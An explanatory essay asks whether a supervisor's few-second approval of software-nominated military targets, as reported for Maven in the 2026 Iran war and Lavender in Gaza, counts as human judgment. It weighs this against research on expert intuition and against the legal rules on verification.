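# Whether rapid expert intuition counts as human judgment over machine-nominated targets

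## How a machine-nominated target reaches a person, and what the rules ask of that person

Several armed forces now use software that searches surveillance data for possible targets. A nomination is the software's proposal to treat a particular object, place or person as a target. The supervisor is the person, of whatever rank or job title, who must approve or reject each nomination before anyone uses force. Because the software works much faster than analysts searching by hand, the supervisor can end up with a long list and little time. Intelligence officers in Israel's campaign in Gaza described spending about 20 seconds on each name.

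Governments that use systems that nominate targets defend them by saying that a human supervisor made the decision. Critics reply that a person who clicks through a list isn't deciding anything. The disagreement is partly legal, since the rules on attacks and on weapons call for verification and human judgment. It is also psychological, because people in some occupations make very good decisions in a few seconds, while people in others only feel as though they do.

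### From sensor data to strike

Suppose a drone films a lorry beside a warehouse. In the detection step, an image-recognition program processes the video, marks a patch of pixels and labels it, perhaps just as "vehicle". These labels can be crude. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the Pentagon's targeting software, described an early version that was meant to tell men, women and children apart. She said the difference was sometimes only three pixels, and Microsoft reduced the categories to people and vehicles. She added that the algorithms have since improved and that this early case does not represent them today.

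The software then scores or ranks each detection by how closely the data match a pattern it has learned, and it may add other material, such as intercepted calls or older intelligence reports. Somebody has to choose a cut-off. A low cut-off makes the list longer and lets in more mistakes, while a high one drops real targets. Whoever sets it has already made a decision about every nomination that follows, usually well before the supervisor starts work.

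The target then appears on a display. Manson compares the American system to "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots, each labelled with its elevation, its coordinates, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. She counts more than 179 data feeds running into that map, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The supervisor sees the system's conclusion about each dot but has to look for the data behind it.

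In review, the supervisor opens the dot, looks at the imagery or the file, and accepts or rejects the target. Accepting it may also approve the strike, or approval may belong to a more senior officer who also weighs the choice of weapon and the likely harm to civilians. Newsmax described a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed the software turning an observed threat into a set of options for a commander that already took the available weapons into account. A commander who joins at that stage is choosing how to strike a target that someone else, or another part of the software, has already identified.

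The attack can follow quickly. In 2022 the United States passed what it called "points of interest" to Ukraine, avoiding the word "target" because it did not want to count as a participant in the war. In one case Manson recounts, Ukrainian forces hit a suspected Russian missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about it. The last step, when it happens, is battle damage assessment, the military's estimate of the effect on the target.

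### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software of this kind is a decision-support system. It gathers data and makes recommendations, but the decision to use force formally remains with a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can "select and engage targets" without further human involvement once someone activates it. The Federation of American Scientists reported this definition when the Pentagon first issued its policy on such weapons in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy does not prohibit them, contrary to a number of news reports.

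The formal difference between a supervised system and an autonomous weapon is one human act between selection and attack. Detection, scoring and ranking could be identical in both. The quality of that act matters much more than its presence, because if a supervisor accepts every nomination without being able to tell a good one from a bad one, the system picks the same targets as an autonomous weapon would, only a few seconds later.

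Not everyone accepts the line. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the more radical proposal of treating the software-run "kill chain", the sequence from detection to destruction, as a weapon system in its own right. The advantage is that the rules would follow the function that picks the target, wherever it sits. But the definition would be broad. A headquarters map that collects reports from human scouts also helps to pick targets, and few people would call it a weapon.

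The person's role may also be changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, covers a revision of American targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes present practice as one in which "a human initiates actions" and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The natural reading is that actions that now wait for a person's approval would go ahead unless a person stopped them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

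### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone footage than they could review. Google was the first main contractor and left after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest. The data firm Palantir now builds the Maven Smart System, which has more than 25,000 accounts across every American regional command. American forces used it widely when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Several figures for its pace have circulated since, but they are not all measures of the same thing.

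| Figure | What it counts | First source | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | US public announcement | Manson, on Democracy Now! |
| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | Targets struck | Center for Strategic and International Studies | Newsmax |
| 11,000 by day 32 | Targets struck | Trump administration | Democracy Now! |
| 1,000 a day, rising to 5,000 with language models | Targets the system could process | Manson's own reporting | GZERO Media |

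The strike figures are consistent. Eleven thousand targets in 32 days is about 344 a day, which is within the think tank's range. The two figures of 1,000 are easy to confuse but measure different things. One is the number of targets struck on the first day of bombing, and the other is the number the software could process in a day before it had language models. Manson also warned that the first day's total was "not exclusively down to AI". It is unknown how many of the 11,000 targets began as machine nominations.

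These numbers also don't measure how long a supervisor looked at each target. Five thousand targets a day is one every 17 seconds, so one person reviewing them all around the clock would have 17 seconds for each. With a hundred people on duty at any moment, each target could get almost half an hour. The figures leave out the number of reviewers, and without it the rate at which the machine produces targets is weak evidence of how quickly people reviewed them.

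The closest thing to a per-person figure comes from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, in a television clip that Democracy Now! replayed. He said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about a thousand targets in the second Gulf War, and that in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Assuming twelve-hour days, that is about five minutes a target, but the figure probably shouldn't be taken literally. Sankar was selling a product, his phrasing was loose, and he was talking about planning as a whole, of which checking the nomination is only a part.

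Manson describes an army artillery targeter, often cited by critics, who distrusted the system at first, came to accept it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little insight into why the machine had flagged them. This is a reporter's account of one man, and GZERO Media does not place him in the Iran war. It is also unclear what happened after he clicked. If he was passing candidates to others who would review them, a quick yes does less damage than if his was the last check. Manson worries that the process leading up to the commander's final decision now moves so fast that the ability to verify is eroding, which would weaken the later checks too.

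The anecdote can also be read more favourably to the targeter. He started sceptical, watched the system work, and changed his mind. Clicking "accept" was a sensible response to experience if the system had been right nearly every time and he had some way of knowing that. If he had no way of knowing, he had merely got used to it. An observer, and quite possibly the targeter himself, could not tell which had happened.

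The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that target development relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other human-led work. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said in a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. Sankar, by contrast, had called Iran the first large-scale operation really driven by AI. Both men had reasons to favor their own accounts. Sankar has software to sell, and Michael was speaking while his government still held back the findings of its inquiry into the strike on a girls' school in Minab. They may both be right, if people find most of the targets and Maven mostly sorts them and matches them to weapons. In that case, hasty supervision is a smaller problem in Iran than one might infer from the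 headline numbers, at least for now.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers would spend about 20 seconds on a name marked by a program called Lavender before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the army disputes the account. The sources said Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people.

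The same officers put the error rate at about 10 percent. By their account, intelligence staff hand-checked a random sample of several hundred of the machine's nominations early in the war and found that about nine in ten had a link to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list. If the rate held over all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them were wrong. The figure measures errors before review, so it doesn't show how many of the bad nominations the officers caught in their 20 seconds.

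The army rejected the account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said its analysts use a database to cross-reference intelligence sources. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In December 2024 it told The Washington Post that its data tools had made a human-led process more accurate.

The officers and the army disagree about what Lavender is and about how targets were reviewed. They contradict each other on the first point, so one side must be wrong or using words very loosely. Their accounts of the review could both be true, since a directive can require an independent examination while the people under it spend 20 seconds. The officers had first-hand knowledge, and the army had a reputation to protect. But six anonymous witnesses to one unit's habits in the first weeks of a war are weak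 evidence for a general figure. The 20 seconds is best taken as a serious report of what some officers did, and it serves as a test case for the rest of this report.

### What the rules require

The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are not civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to verify as customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified it.

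How much checking the rules require depends mostly on the word "feasible", which states generally read as whatever is practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. A gunner under fire may therefore do less than a planner in a headquarters, and a target about to drive into a tunnel leaves less time than a building does. But the word still constrains an attacker who chooses the pace. Checking 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. At twenty minutes each, fifty analysts on eight-hour shifts would have needed about a month. Some of those names would have needed a decision sooner, and an attacker who locates a person may have only a short time to strike. But analysts could have done much of the checking before then, so an army that says it had no time owes an explanation of why it did not check earlier.

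The presumption in Article 50 raises a different difficulty because it applies only once somebody has a doubt. The article gives no threshold, so a score of 90 out of 100 might count as doubt or as near-certainty. A supervisor who sees only a dot and a label may feel no doubt, because they have no other information that could raise one.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires that weapon systems with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. The weapon may then operate by itself, without manual control or even a human in the loop. One act of judgment at the start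 can therefore satisfy the directive for many targets.

The directive may not strictly apply to Maven, since it governs functions in weapon systems and Maven is officially a tool that advises. Pentagon officials hold themselves to its language anyway. Michael told his audience in November that there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level. Period." In June Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV. That promise is stricter than the directive because it requires someone to exercise judgment on each target. For a nominated target, that person is the supervisor.

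The directive's wording is under review. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks if a revision curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. By law the secretary must tell the defense committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but telling the committees does not make the new wording public. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest that anyone can quote with confidence.

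Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, and drafts from those talks include the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries pressed for binding rules around the time of the conference, while the United States, Russia and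 Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single objector can block an agreement. The group's mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons, and it is unclear whether the resulting instrument would apply to a system that waits for a person to click before acting.

None of these texts sets a minimum time for judgment. The terms "feasible", "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" make it depend on the circumstances. There is a decent argument for this, since a minimum of, say, two minutes would be far too long for a crew facing an incoming missile and far too short for a strike on a family home, and a supervisor could always wait two minutes and then approve the strike without considering it. But without a minimum, a government can also meet the wording simply by having a person present. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure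 control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

If the time a supervisor takes cannot show whether they exercised judgment, the answer must depend on something about the choice itself. Can a choice made in a few seconds be judgment, or does judgment require stopping to weigh reasons? If a fast choice can be judgment, is the supervisor's a skilled one?

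## How experts choose quickly without comparing options

Experienced firefighters and naval officers often decide what to do in less than a minute, and by their own accounts they rarely compare options. The best-known explanation is the recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues developed from interviews with fire commanders in 1985. The model is also the best defense of reviewing nominated targets quickly, because if a supervisor's quick approval works the way a fire commander's quick order does, its speed is no objection to it.

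### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, divides the model into three variants. In the simplest, a plain match, the decision-maker recognises a situation as typical. This gives them a sense of which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic, and what people normally do in such a case. They then take that usual action.

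*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a commander who sent a crew into a burning house with a hose. The interviewers pointed out that the crew could have broken some back windows and sprayed the fire through them, perhaps sooner. The commander had never considered this, because he knew well that water from the back would have driven the fire further into the house.

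Decision-makers use the diagnosis variant when a situation is unclear or something happens that doesn't fit. They try to work out what is going on, either by matching features against familiar kinds of situation or by building a story that would explain them. In Klein's example, a naval officer could explain the erratic course of an unidentified aircraft by supposing it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. Once decision-makers settle on an explanation, they often know what to do.

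In the third variant, mental simulation, the decision-maker imagines carrying out an action. If they foresee a problem, they repair the plan or drop it and try the next one. One commander found a semi-conscious woman dangling face down from the supports of a sign at a highway overpass. He thought of the standard rescue harness, imagined turning her over to attach it, and saw that this would endanger both her and his crew. A strap, another standard device, had the same drawback, and he could find no other way to use it that was simple enough. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These belts fasten from behind. He did all this less than a minute after arriving.

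The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have used a rope. With this method, the decision-maker looks for an action that will do and stops looking once one turns up. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, called this "satisficing".

### Recognition and the two kinds of thinking

Simon also supplied the usual definition of skilled intuition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory, and the memory provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. Kahneman and Klein endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuition and the two had expected to disagree. They liked the definition partly because it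 removes the mystery. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing the same kind of thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired. She may be unable to name the cue, but it has to exist, and she must have had the chance to learn it.

Psychologists commonly distinguish automatic thinking from deliberate thinking. Automatic thinking is involuntary and takes almost no effort, as when a person recognises a face. Deliberate thinking is controlled and effortful, as when a person multiplies 17 by 24, and it draws on a limited supply of attention. Checking one's own first impression is also deliberate, and people do it less well when they are occupied with another demanding task.

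Kahneman and Klein point out that the recognition-primed decision model includes both an automatic process, which brings a promising action to mind, and a deliberate one, which tests the action by imagining how it would go. An expert can therefore deliberate without comparing options. The commander at the overpass, for example, considered four ideas but didn't compare them with each other. In a plain match, however, the expert recognises the situation and acts without deliberating.

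### Evidence from fires, warships, hospitals and chess

For the fire study, Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years' service, about 32 incidents they had found challenging. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and asked what the officer had noticed and considered at each point where he or she could have acted differently.

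The researchers identified 156 decision points. At 127 of them, or 81 percent, the officers recognised the situation as typical and took the typical action. They consciously compared options at 18 points and had to invent an option at 11. By their own estimates, 78 percent of the decisions took less than a minute. The researchers had expected the officers to compare two options at a time, and had considered even that a radical idea.

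One fire, at an oil pumping station, went very differently. It burned for a week in midwinter, and the local chiefs had never dealt with anything like it. They argued at length, spent the third day just planning, and eventually brought in consultants who had fought such fires. Of the 22 decisions made there, 12 involved comparing or inventing options, against 17 of 134 at all the other incidents. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, from ShadowBox Training, a company that trains people in this style of decision-making, incorrectly says that most of the exceptions came from this one fire. The study's own table shows that 17 of the 29 came from other incidents. Still, the difference in rates is large, and it suggests that fast recognition depends on having seen the particular kind of problem before, since the chiefs' years of service on house fires did not help them with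 burning oil tanks.

The naval study is closer to targeting. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) is based on interviews about 14 incidents with 31 experienced people from Aegis cruisers, the type of American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988. Of the 183 decisions covered, 103 were about what was happening, and most of the rest were about what to do.

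Klein gives a more detailed breakdown from a later paper he wrote with Kaempf, Wolf and Thordsen (1996) on the same type of ship. To work out what was happening, the officers matched features 87 percent of the time and built a story 12 percent of the time. Klein adds that in several incidents the story was the key part of the decision. Of the 78 choices of action the paper covers, the officers made about 61 without deliberate evaluation, about 14 after imagining the action, and about 3 after comparing options.

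Experts sometimes can't explain how they know something. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993), as Kahneman and Klein recount, studied neonatal intensive care nurses who could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first say how they did it. By taking them back through particular cases, the researchers identified a set of cues. Some were missing from the medical and nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and built a training programme on them. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used similar methods to study how nurses recognize necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborns, and also found knowledge that was missing from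 nursing texts of the time.

In the nurse study, unlike the fire study, a laboratory test later showed whether the baby was infected. Reviewing remembered cases shows which cues the nurses used, but not how often they suspected an infection that wasn't there.

Chess allows a much cleaner test. Klein, Wolf, Militello and Zsambok (1995) asked 16 players, some mediocre and some very strong, to think aloud about four positions from real games, then compared the first move each player mentioned in each position with grandmasters' assessments. The grandmasters had judged about one in six of the legal moves worth playing, and 41 of the players' 64 first ideas were among those moves. A first idea was therefore about four times as likely to be good as a move picked at random, although more than a third of the first ideas were not moves the grandmasters considered worth playing.

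An earlier experiment by Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared chess players' moves in ordinary tournament play, where they had about 2.6 minutes a move, with their moves in "blitz" games, where they had about six seconds. The weaker players' blunder rate rose from 11 to 25 percent in blitz, while the experts' stayed at 7 or 8 percent. This is probably the best evidence for the view that a few seconds can be enough. It also shows that a few seconds are enough only for some people, since the weaker players were hardly beginners and their blunder rate more than doubled.

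### What these studies cannot show

Apart from the chess, this evidence comes mostly from people describing their decisions afterwards, sometimes years afterwards. People tend to remember decisions as simpler than they were. An officer who weighed two options for three seconds in a burning building might remember only the one he took. Klein cites a 1994 study by Randel and colleagues that provides some evidence against this worry. They questioned electronic warfare technicians during a simulated task and classified only two of 38 decisions as comparisons.

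People also can't report on mental work they weren't aware of. The interviews are therefore good evidence that fire commanders rarely compare options consciously, but poor evidence about what produced the first option. Klein and colleagues acknowledged this, offering the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm proof of the model. In their favour, they deliberately asked about rules and comparisons first, and the officers insisted that they had made no comparisons. But the researchers sorted the answers into categories themselves, without formally testing whether independent coders would have agreed.

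The 81 percent figure may overstate how often experts skip a comparison worth making, because of how decisions were counted. A moment counted as a decision point if at least two options had existed. When the officers could think of no alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one, and even asked about options that a novice "might be foolish enough to consider". Nobody would expect a veteran to weigh a foolish option carefully, so including these moments raises the share of decisions made without comparison.

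Kahneman and Klein note that researchers in this field also usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. They accept this as good enough to separate the best practitioners from the mediocre ones. That may be true in a fire department, where colleagues see the damage, but reputation is less reliable where colleagues can't see who was right.

The most serious gap in this evidence concerns accuracy. Klein and colleagues said they were studying how the commanders decided, not whether they decided correctly, and they came across some errors of judgment. The naval figures also describe methods rather than accuracy. Of the four main studies, only the chess experiment compared every choice with an outside standard. Klein does cite one experiment that measured the performance of military subjects. Driskell, Salas and Hall (1994) trained experienced naval officers to scan all the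 relevant information and review it before deciding, and these officers did worse than those who were free to look only at what they needed. A rule that makes skilled people slow down can therefore do harm, but this doesn't show that everyone who decides quickly is skilled.

### A commander's decision and a supervisor's review

Klein and colleagues had a category for decisions in which someone outside supplies the options and the commander selects one. None of the 156 decisions fell into it, so the fire study contains no example of what a supervisor of machine-nominated targets routinely does. In 1988 the researchers hypothesized that software that supplied options would go unused or make decisions worse under time pressure, and that software that helped people understand the situation would improve them, but their data could not test either prediction.

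Checking an answer someone else supplies can be far easier than finding it. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle in which people must find one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few find it quickly, but nearly everyone accepts "sky" as soon as they hear it. Kahneman and Klein say much the same of chess, where other grandmasters could see that a star player's idea was sound once someone led them through it. Checking is easy in these cases because the person checking can see all three words or the whole board. A supervisor who sees only a labelled dot on a map lacks the information needed to check the label.

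Fire commanders also accept summaries. At one apartment fire, crews reported that the building was too dangerous and that they were pulling out. The commander took their word without going to look, because he was confident that they would have carried on if they could. At a plastics factory, a captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of hand, but a commander who had not worked with him before gave the report too little weight. The captain had to climb down and repeat it face to face. A commander who relies on other people's reports is still exercising skill if he knows how far to trust them. A supervisor might know a program well enough to do the same, but we can't assume that from the fire study.

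The supervisor's task also differs from that of the fire commanders, who mostly had to decide what to do. A supervisor mainly has to identify what is on the screen, which is closer to the diagnosis that made up more than half of the decisions in the Aegis study. Some diagnoses are instant. An analyst who has studied missile launchers for years may recognise one in a drone image at a glance, and that recognition is no less skilled because software found the image. By contrast, the officers in Gaza said they spent their 20 seconds mostly checking that the person was a man. They probably recognised that correctly, but it was very little evidence of whether he was a militant.

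The 20 seconds also measures something different from a fire commander's "less than a minute". Klein and colleagues conceded that their estimates covered only the choice of action and left out the time the officer had spent taking in the situation, which in many cases was the most important part. A supervisor who opens an unfamiliar file has to do both in the 20 seconds. The comparison is much fairer if the supervisor has been watching the same street for a week.

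The commander also keeps watching after giving an order. When water reaches the source of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. If it doesn't, the commander knows that the diagnosis was wrong. One officer sprayed what looked like the source of a house fire, but the water had little effect, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He couldn't explain this, but it didn't match what he expected, so he ordered his crew out. Within a minute the floor collapsed into the basement, where the real fire was. A supervisor can't form such an expectation from a still image and a score, and one who moves on to the next name after 20 seconds wouldn't see it fail.

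Klein warned in 1997, well before the present systems existed, that software which digests data before people see it could stop experts from using their skill. Veteran weapons directors on airborne radar planes told his team that they had understood the situation better in their old jobs on the ground, where they marked each target on the radar screen with a grease pencil. The best weather forecasters in another study sometimes plotted data by hand because the computer's version was too coarse. The veterans' sense of how well they understood isn't a measure of how well they did, but they had done the work both ways, and few critics or defenders of targeting software have.

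Mental simulation can be quick enough to fit into a review that lasts only seconds. A rescue commander who found a driver trapped in a wrecked car took a few seconds to imagine pushing off the severed roof and lifting the man out, and he ran through it at least twice before giving the order. A supervisor could do something similar in 20 seconds. But simulation takes effort, and people often skip effortful checks. The Aegis officers imagined the action beforehand in fewer than one in five choices. A supervisor working down a long list will probably drop this step early, although none of these experiments shortened a supervisor's review to see which steps were dropped first.

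Mental simulation tests whether an action will work, so losing it would also harm identification less than one might expect. A supervisor who imagines a strike on a house may well notice that it would also destroy the house next door, which is a good reason to keep the step. But the imagined strike succeeds whoever is inside. To catch a mistaken identity, the supervisor needs to imagine an innocent explanation for the evidence, like the lost helicopter. An Aegis officer could do that because the aircraft's track was on the screen. A supervisor who sees only a score has no facts to build an explanation from, and more time would not help unless the system also showed what the score was based on.

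Klein speculated that recognition suits experienced people who are short of time in changing conditions, but he never recommended it for every decision. Careful comparison makes more sense when there is plenty of time or when the decision-maker must justify the choice to others. The example of the fire commanders therefore doesn't justify an army approving a strike in seconds when it could have taken longer.

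## Whether judgment requires deliberation

A critic can accept all the research on fire commanders and still deny that a supervisor who approves a nomination in five seconds has judged anything. On this view the trouble lies in the kind of thinking involved, however often it gives the right answer. The argument has three premises:

1. The rules on the use of force require human judgment.
2. Judging means weighing reasons for and against.
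3. Someone who recognises a thing and acts at once doesn't weigh reasons.

If all three are true, quickly approving a target by recognition isn't the judgment the rules require, however much practice the person has had.

The Pentagon's directive asks for human judgment, while the treaty duty is to verify targets, which people can sometimes do just by looking. Neither sets a minimum time. The rule of proportionality comes closest to requiring deliberation. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so nobody can apply it without comparing the two. An experienced officer may see instantly that flattening a block of flats to kill one sentry would be excessive. In a closer case, someone has to find out who lives in the flats, which takes longer than five seconds. The argument for requiring deliberation is therefore much stronger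 for deciding whether to attack than for identifying the target. A supervisor who only identifies targets can leave the comparison to a senior officer, provided that officer actually makes it.

The claim that judging means weighing reasons doesn't fit how people use the word. A tennis line judge calls a ball out in under a second, and players may say the judgment was wrong, but they don't deny that the judge made one. *The Concept of Mind* (1949), by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, describes a logical problem with the claim as well. People can deliberate intelligently or stupidly, for example by picking out the facts that matter or missing them. If acting intelligently always required deliberating first, then deliberating intelligently would require an earlier round of deliberation, and nobody could ever begin. Some good judgment must therefore happen without deliberation. Ryle's argument doesn't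 show that identifying a target is one of those cases, and there are serious arguments that it isn't.

### Sharkey's case for slow thinking

Noel Sharkey is a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he proposed basing the control of weapons on what psychologists know about human decisions. He gave a shorter version, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), to the governments that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. He accepts that automatic thinking is fine for cycling or tennis, but says it has four faults that make it dangerous for choosing targets.

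Rapid intuition suppresses doubt, so something that might be a legitimate target simply looks like one. It also leads people to invent causes and intentions. In Sharkey's example, people loading muckrakes onto a truck can appear to be loading rifles. Observers relying on intuition tend to believe suggestions, including a computer's. They also ignore missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile to an observer who hasn't noticed the wolf attacking the man's goats.

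Sharkey then ranks five levels of control. In the ideal one, a person with full awareness of the target area deliberates before starting any attack. He would consider letting software list targets for a person to choose from, if that person had enough time and attention to deliberate about them. He rejects the other three, in which the software selects a target and a person must approve it, has a short time to veto the attack, or is not involved at all. Most reviews of nominated targets are approvals, so he rules them out. But choosing from a list is hard to distinguish from approving, because an officer who works down a ranked list and accepts or rejects each entry is arguably doing both.

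His evidence against approval is an experiment by Mary Cummings on software for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the software's recommendations were wrong, operators who had to approve them were significantly less accurate. For the veto he cites the American Patriot batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq, killing three airmen. (Sharkey dates this to 2004, but it happened during the 2003 invasion.)

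This is evidence that people who approve a machine's choices often judge badly. It doesn't show that they aren't judging, and Sharkey mostly argues about reliability rather than the meaning of "judgment". Not all of his examples support slow deliberation either. He says "a quick look around" might reveal the wolf. An analyst with only a close-up of the man would still not see it after ten minutes, because the picture is too narrow, and could spend that time building a careful case that he was a fighter.

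The four faults also describe automatic thinking in general. Sharkey takes them from a 2011 book by Kahneman, who two years earlier had agreed with Klein that some experts can rely on their intuition. In trained people, automatic thinking can raise doubt as well as suppress it. The fire officer who pulled his crew out of a strangely quiet house felt that something was wrong before he could explain why.

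Sharkey's argument works better as a precaution. Supervisors can't tell by introspection whether their quick certainty comes from skill or only feels as if it does, and an army may not know either. In that case, requiring time to deliberate is sensible even though some experts could do without it. Sharkey points out that stress and pressure easily disrupt deliberate thinking, so an army that wants supervisors to deliberate has to give them the time and quiet to do it, rather than only telling them to be careful.

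### Setting the balance of errors in advance

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that a person who steps in at the last moment is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and one has now appeared. Soldiers could mistakenly let a dangerous van go or destroy a harmless one. Santoro says that commanders and political leaders should make the judgment before the fighting starts by deciding how to balance these errors, and that the system should then apply the balance consistently.

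Santoro gives no numbers, but an example shows what such a decision involves. Suppose commanders decide that destroying a harmless van is nine times as bad as letting a dangerous one go. If a van is 90 percent likely to be dangerous, striking it carries a 10 percent chance of the worse error, and holding fire carries a 90 percent chance of the lesser one. The expected harm is equal either way, so the commanders should strike when the probability is above 90 percent and hold fire when it is below. Choosing the nine-to-one ratio is a moral judgment that calls for deliberation, and Santoro is right that a tired operator shouldn't choose it again for every van.

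But the cut-off is no use until someone or something estimates the probability that this particular van is dangerous. A score of 90 out of 100 means a 90 percent chance only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten vans with that score were dangerous. Even then, a sound cut-off only controls how many mistakes the system makes, and doesn't identify which of the ten vans is harmless. Santoro is right that no system can eliminate both kinds of error, but better information can reduce both at once. A supervisor who watched a family load the van an hour ago can spare it without letting any dangerous van through.

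Santoro would reply that if the cues people use are systematic, engineers can build them into a model, and if they aren't, the person is relying on intuition shaped by stress and tiredness, which is no basis for killing anyone. The neonatal nurses are a counterexample, since a program built from the textbooks of the time would have missed some of their cues. Santoro also limits his claim to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". This narrows the claim a lot, because the description fits a supervisor looking at a labelled dot quite well but does not fit one who has been watching the street.

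He still wants people at the tactical level, but as monitors who look for signs that the whole system is failing. He thinks this is compatible with the Pentagon's directive, which doesn't say where in the process the judgment must happen, and he seems to be right. But this arrangement would not fulfill the Pentagon official's promise of human judgment in every targeting decision.

### Trained intuition as practical wisdom

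The opposite view is that a trained person's quick response is judgment at its best. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw this view from Aristotle. A person with practical wisdom sees what a situation calls for and does it, mostly without applying rules. Rules are a fallback for unusual cases where even an experienced person is unsure. One of Wood and Rebera's examples is the "naked soldier", an enemy whom soldiers may lawfully attack but who is bathing or sitting in the sun. A targeting system might correctly mark him as a combatant, but a person might stop even though they weren't looking for a reason to.

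Wood and Rebera's more original claim is that people can apply this sensitivity to the machine. An animal handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning but still learns from small signs what the dog is doing and when it is about to fail. An operator could get to know a large neural network in the same way, although nobody can fully trace how it turns its inputs into an output. The operator's sense that something is off about a nomination would then be a skilled reading of the machine, even if the operator couldn't say what was off.

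Wood and Rebera offer an argument without experimental evidence, and their analogy with dog handlers has weak points. A handler sees the dog all day and soon finds out when it was wrong. Some software also changes faster than a dog does. Wood and Rebera mention that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version. They use this to explain why such systems are hard to understand, but it also makes it just as hard to become familiar with one. An operator whose system was retrained every month would have to be careful about relying on habits formed with an earlier version.

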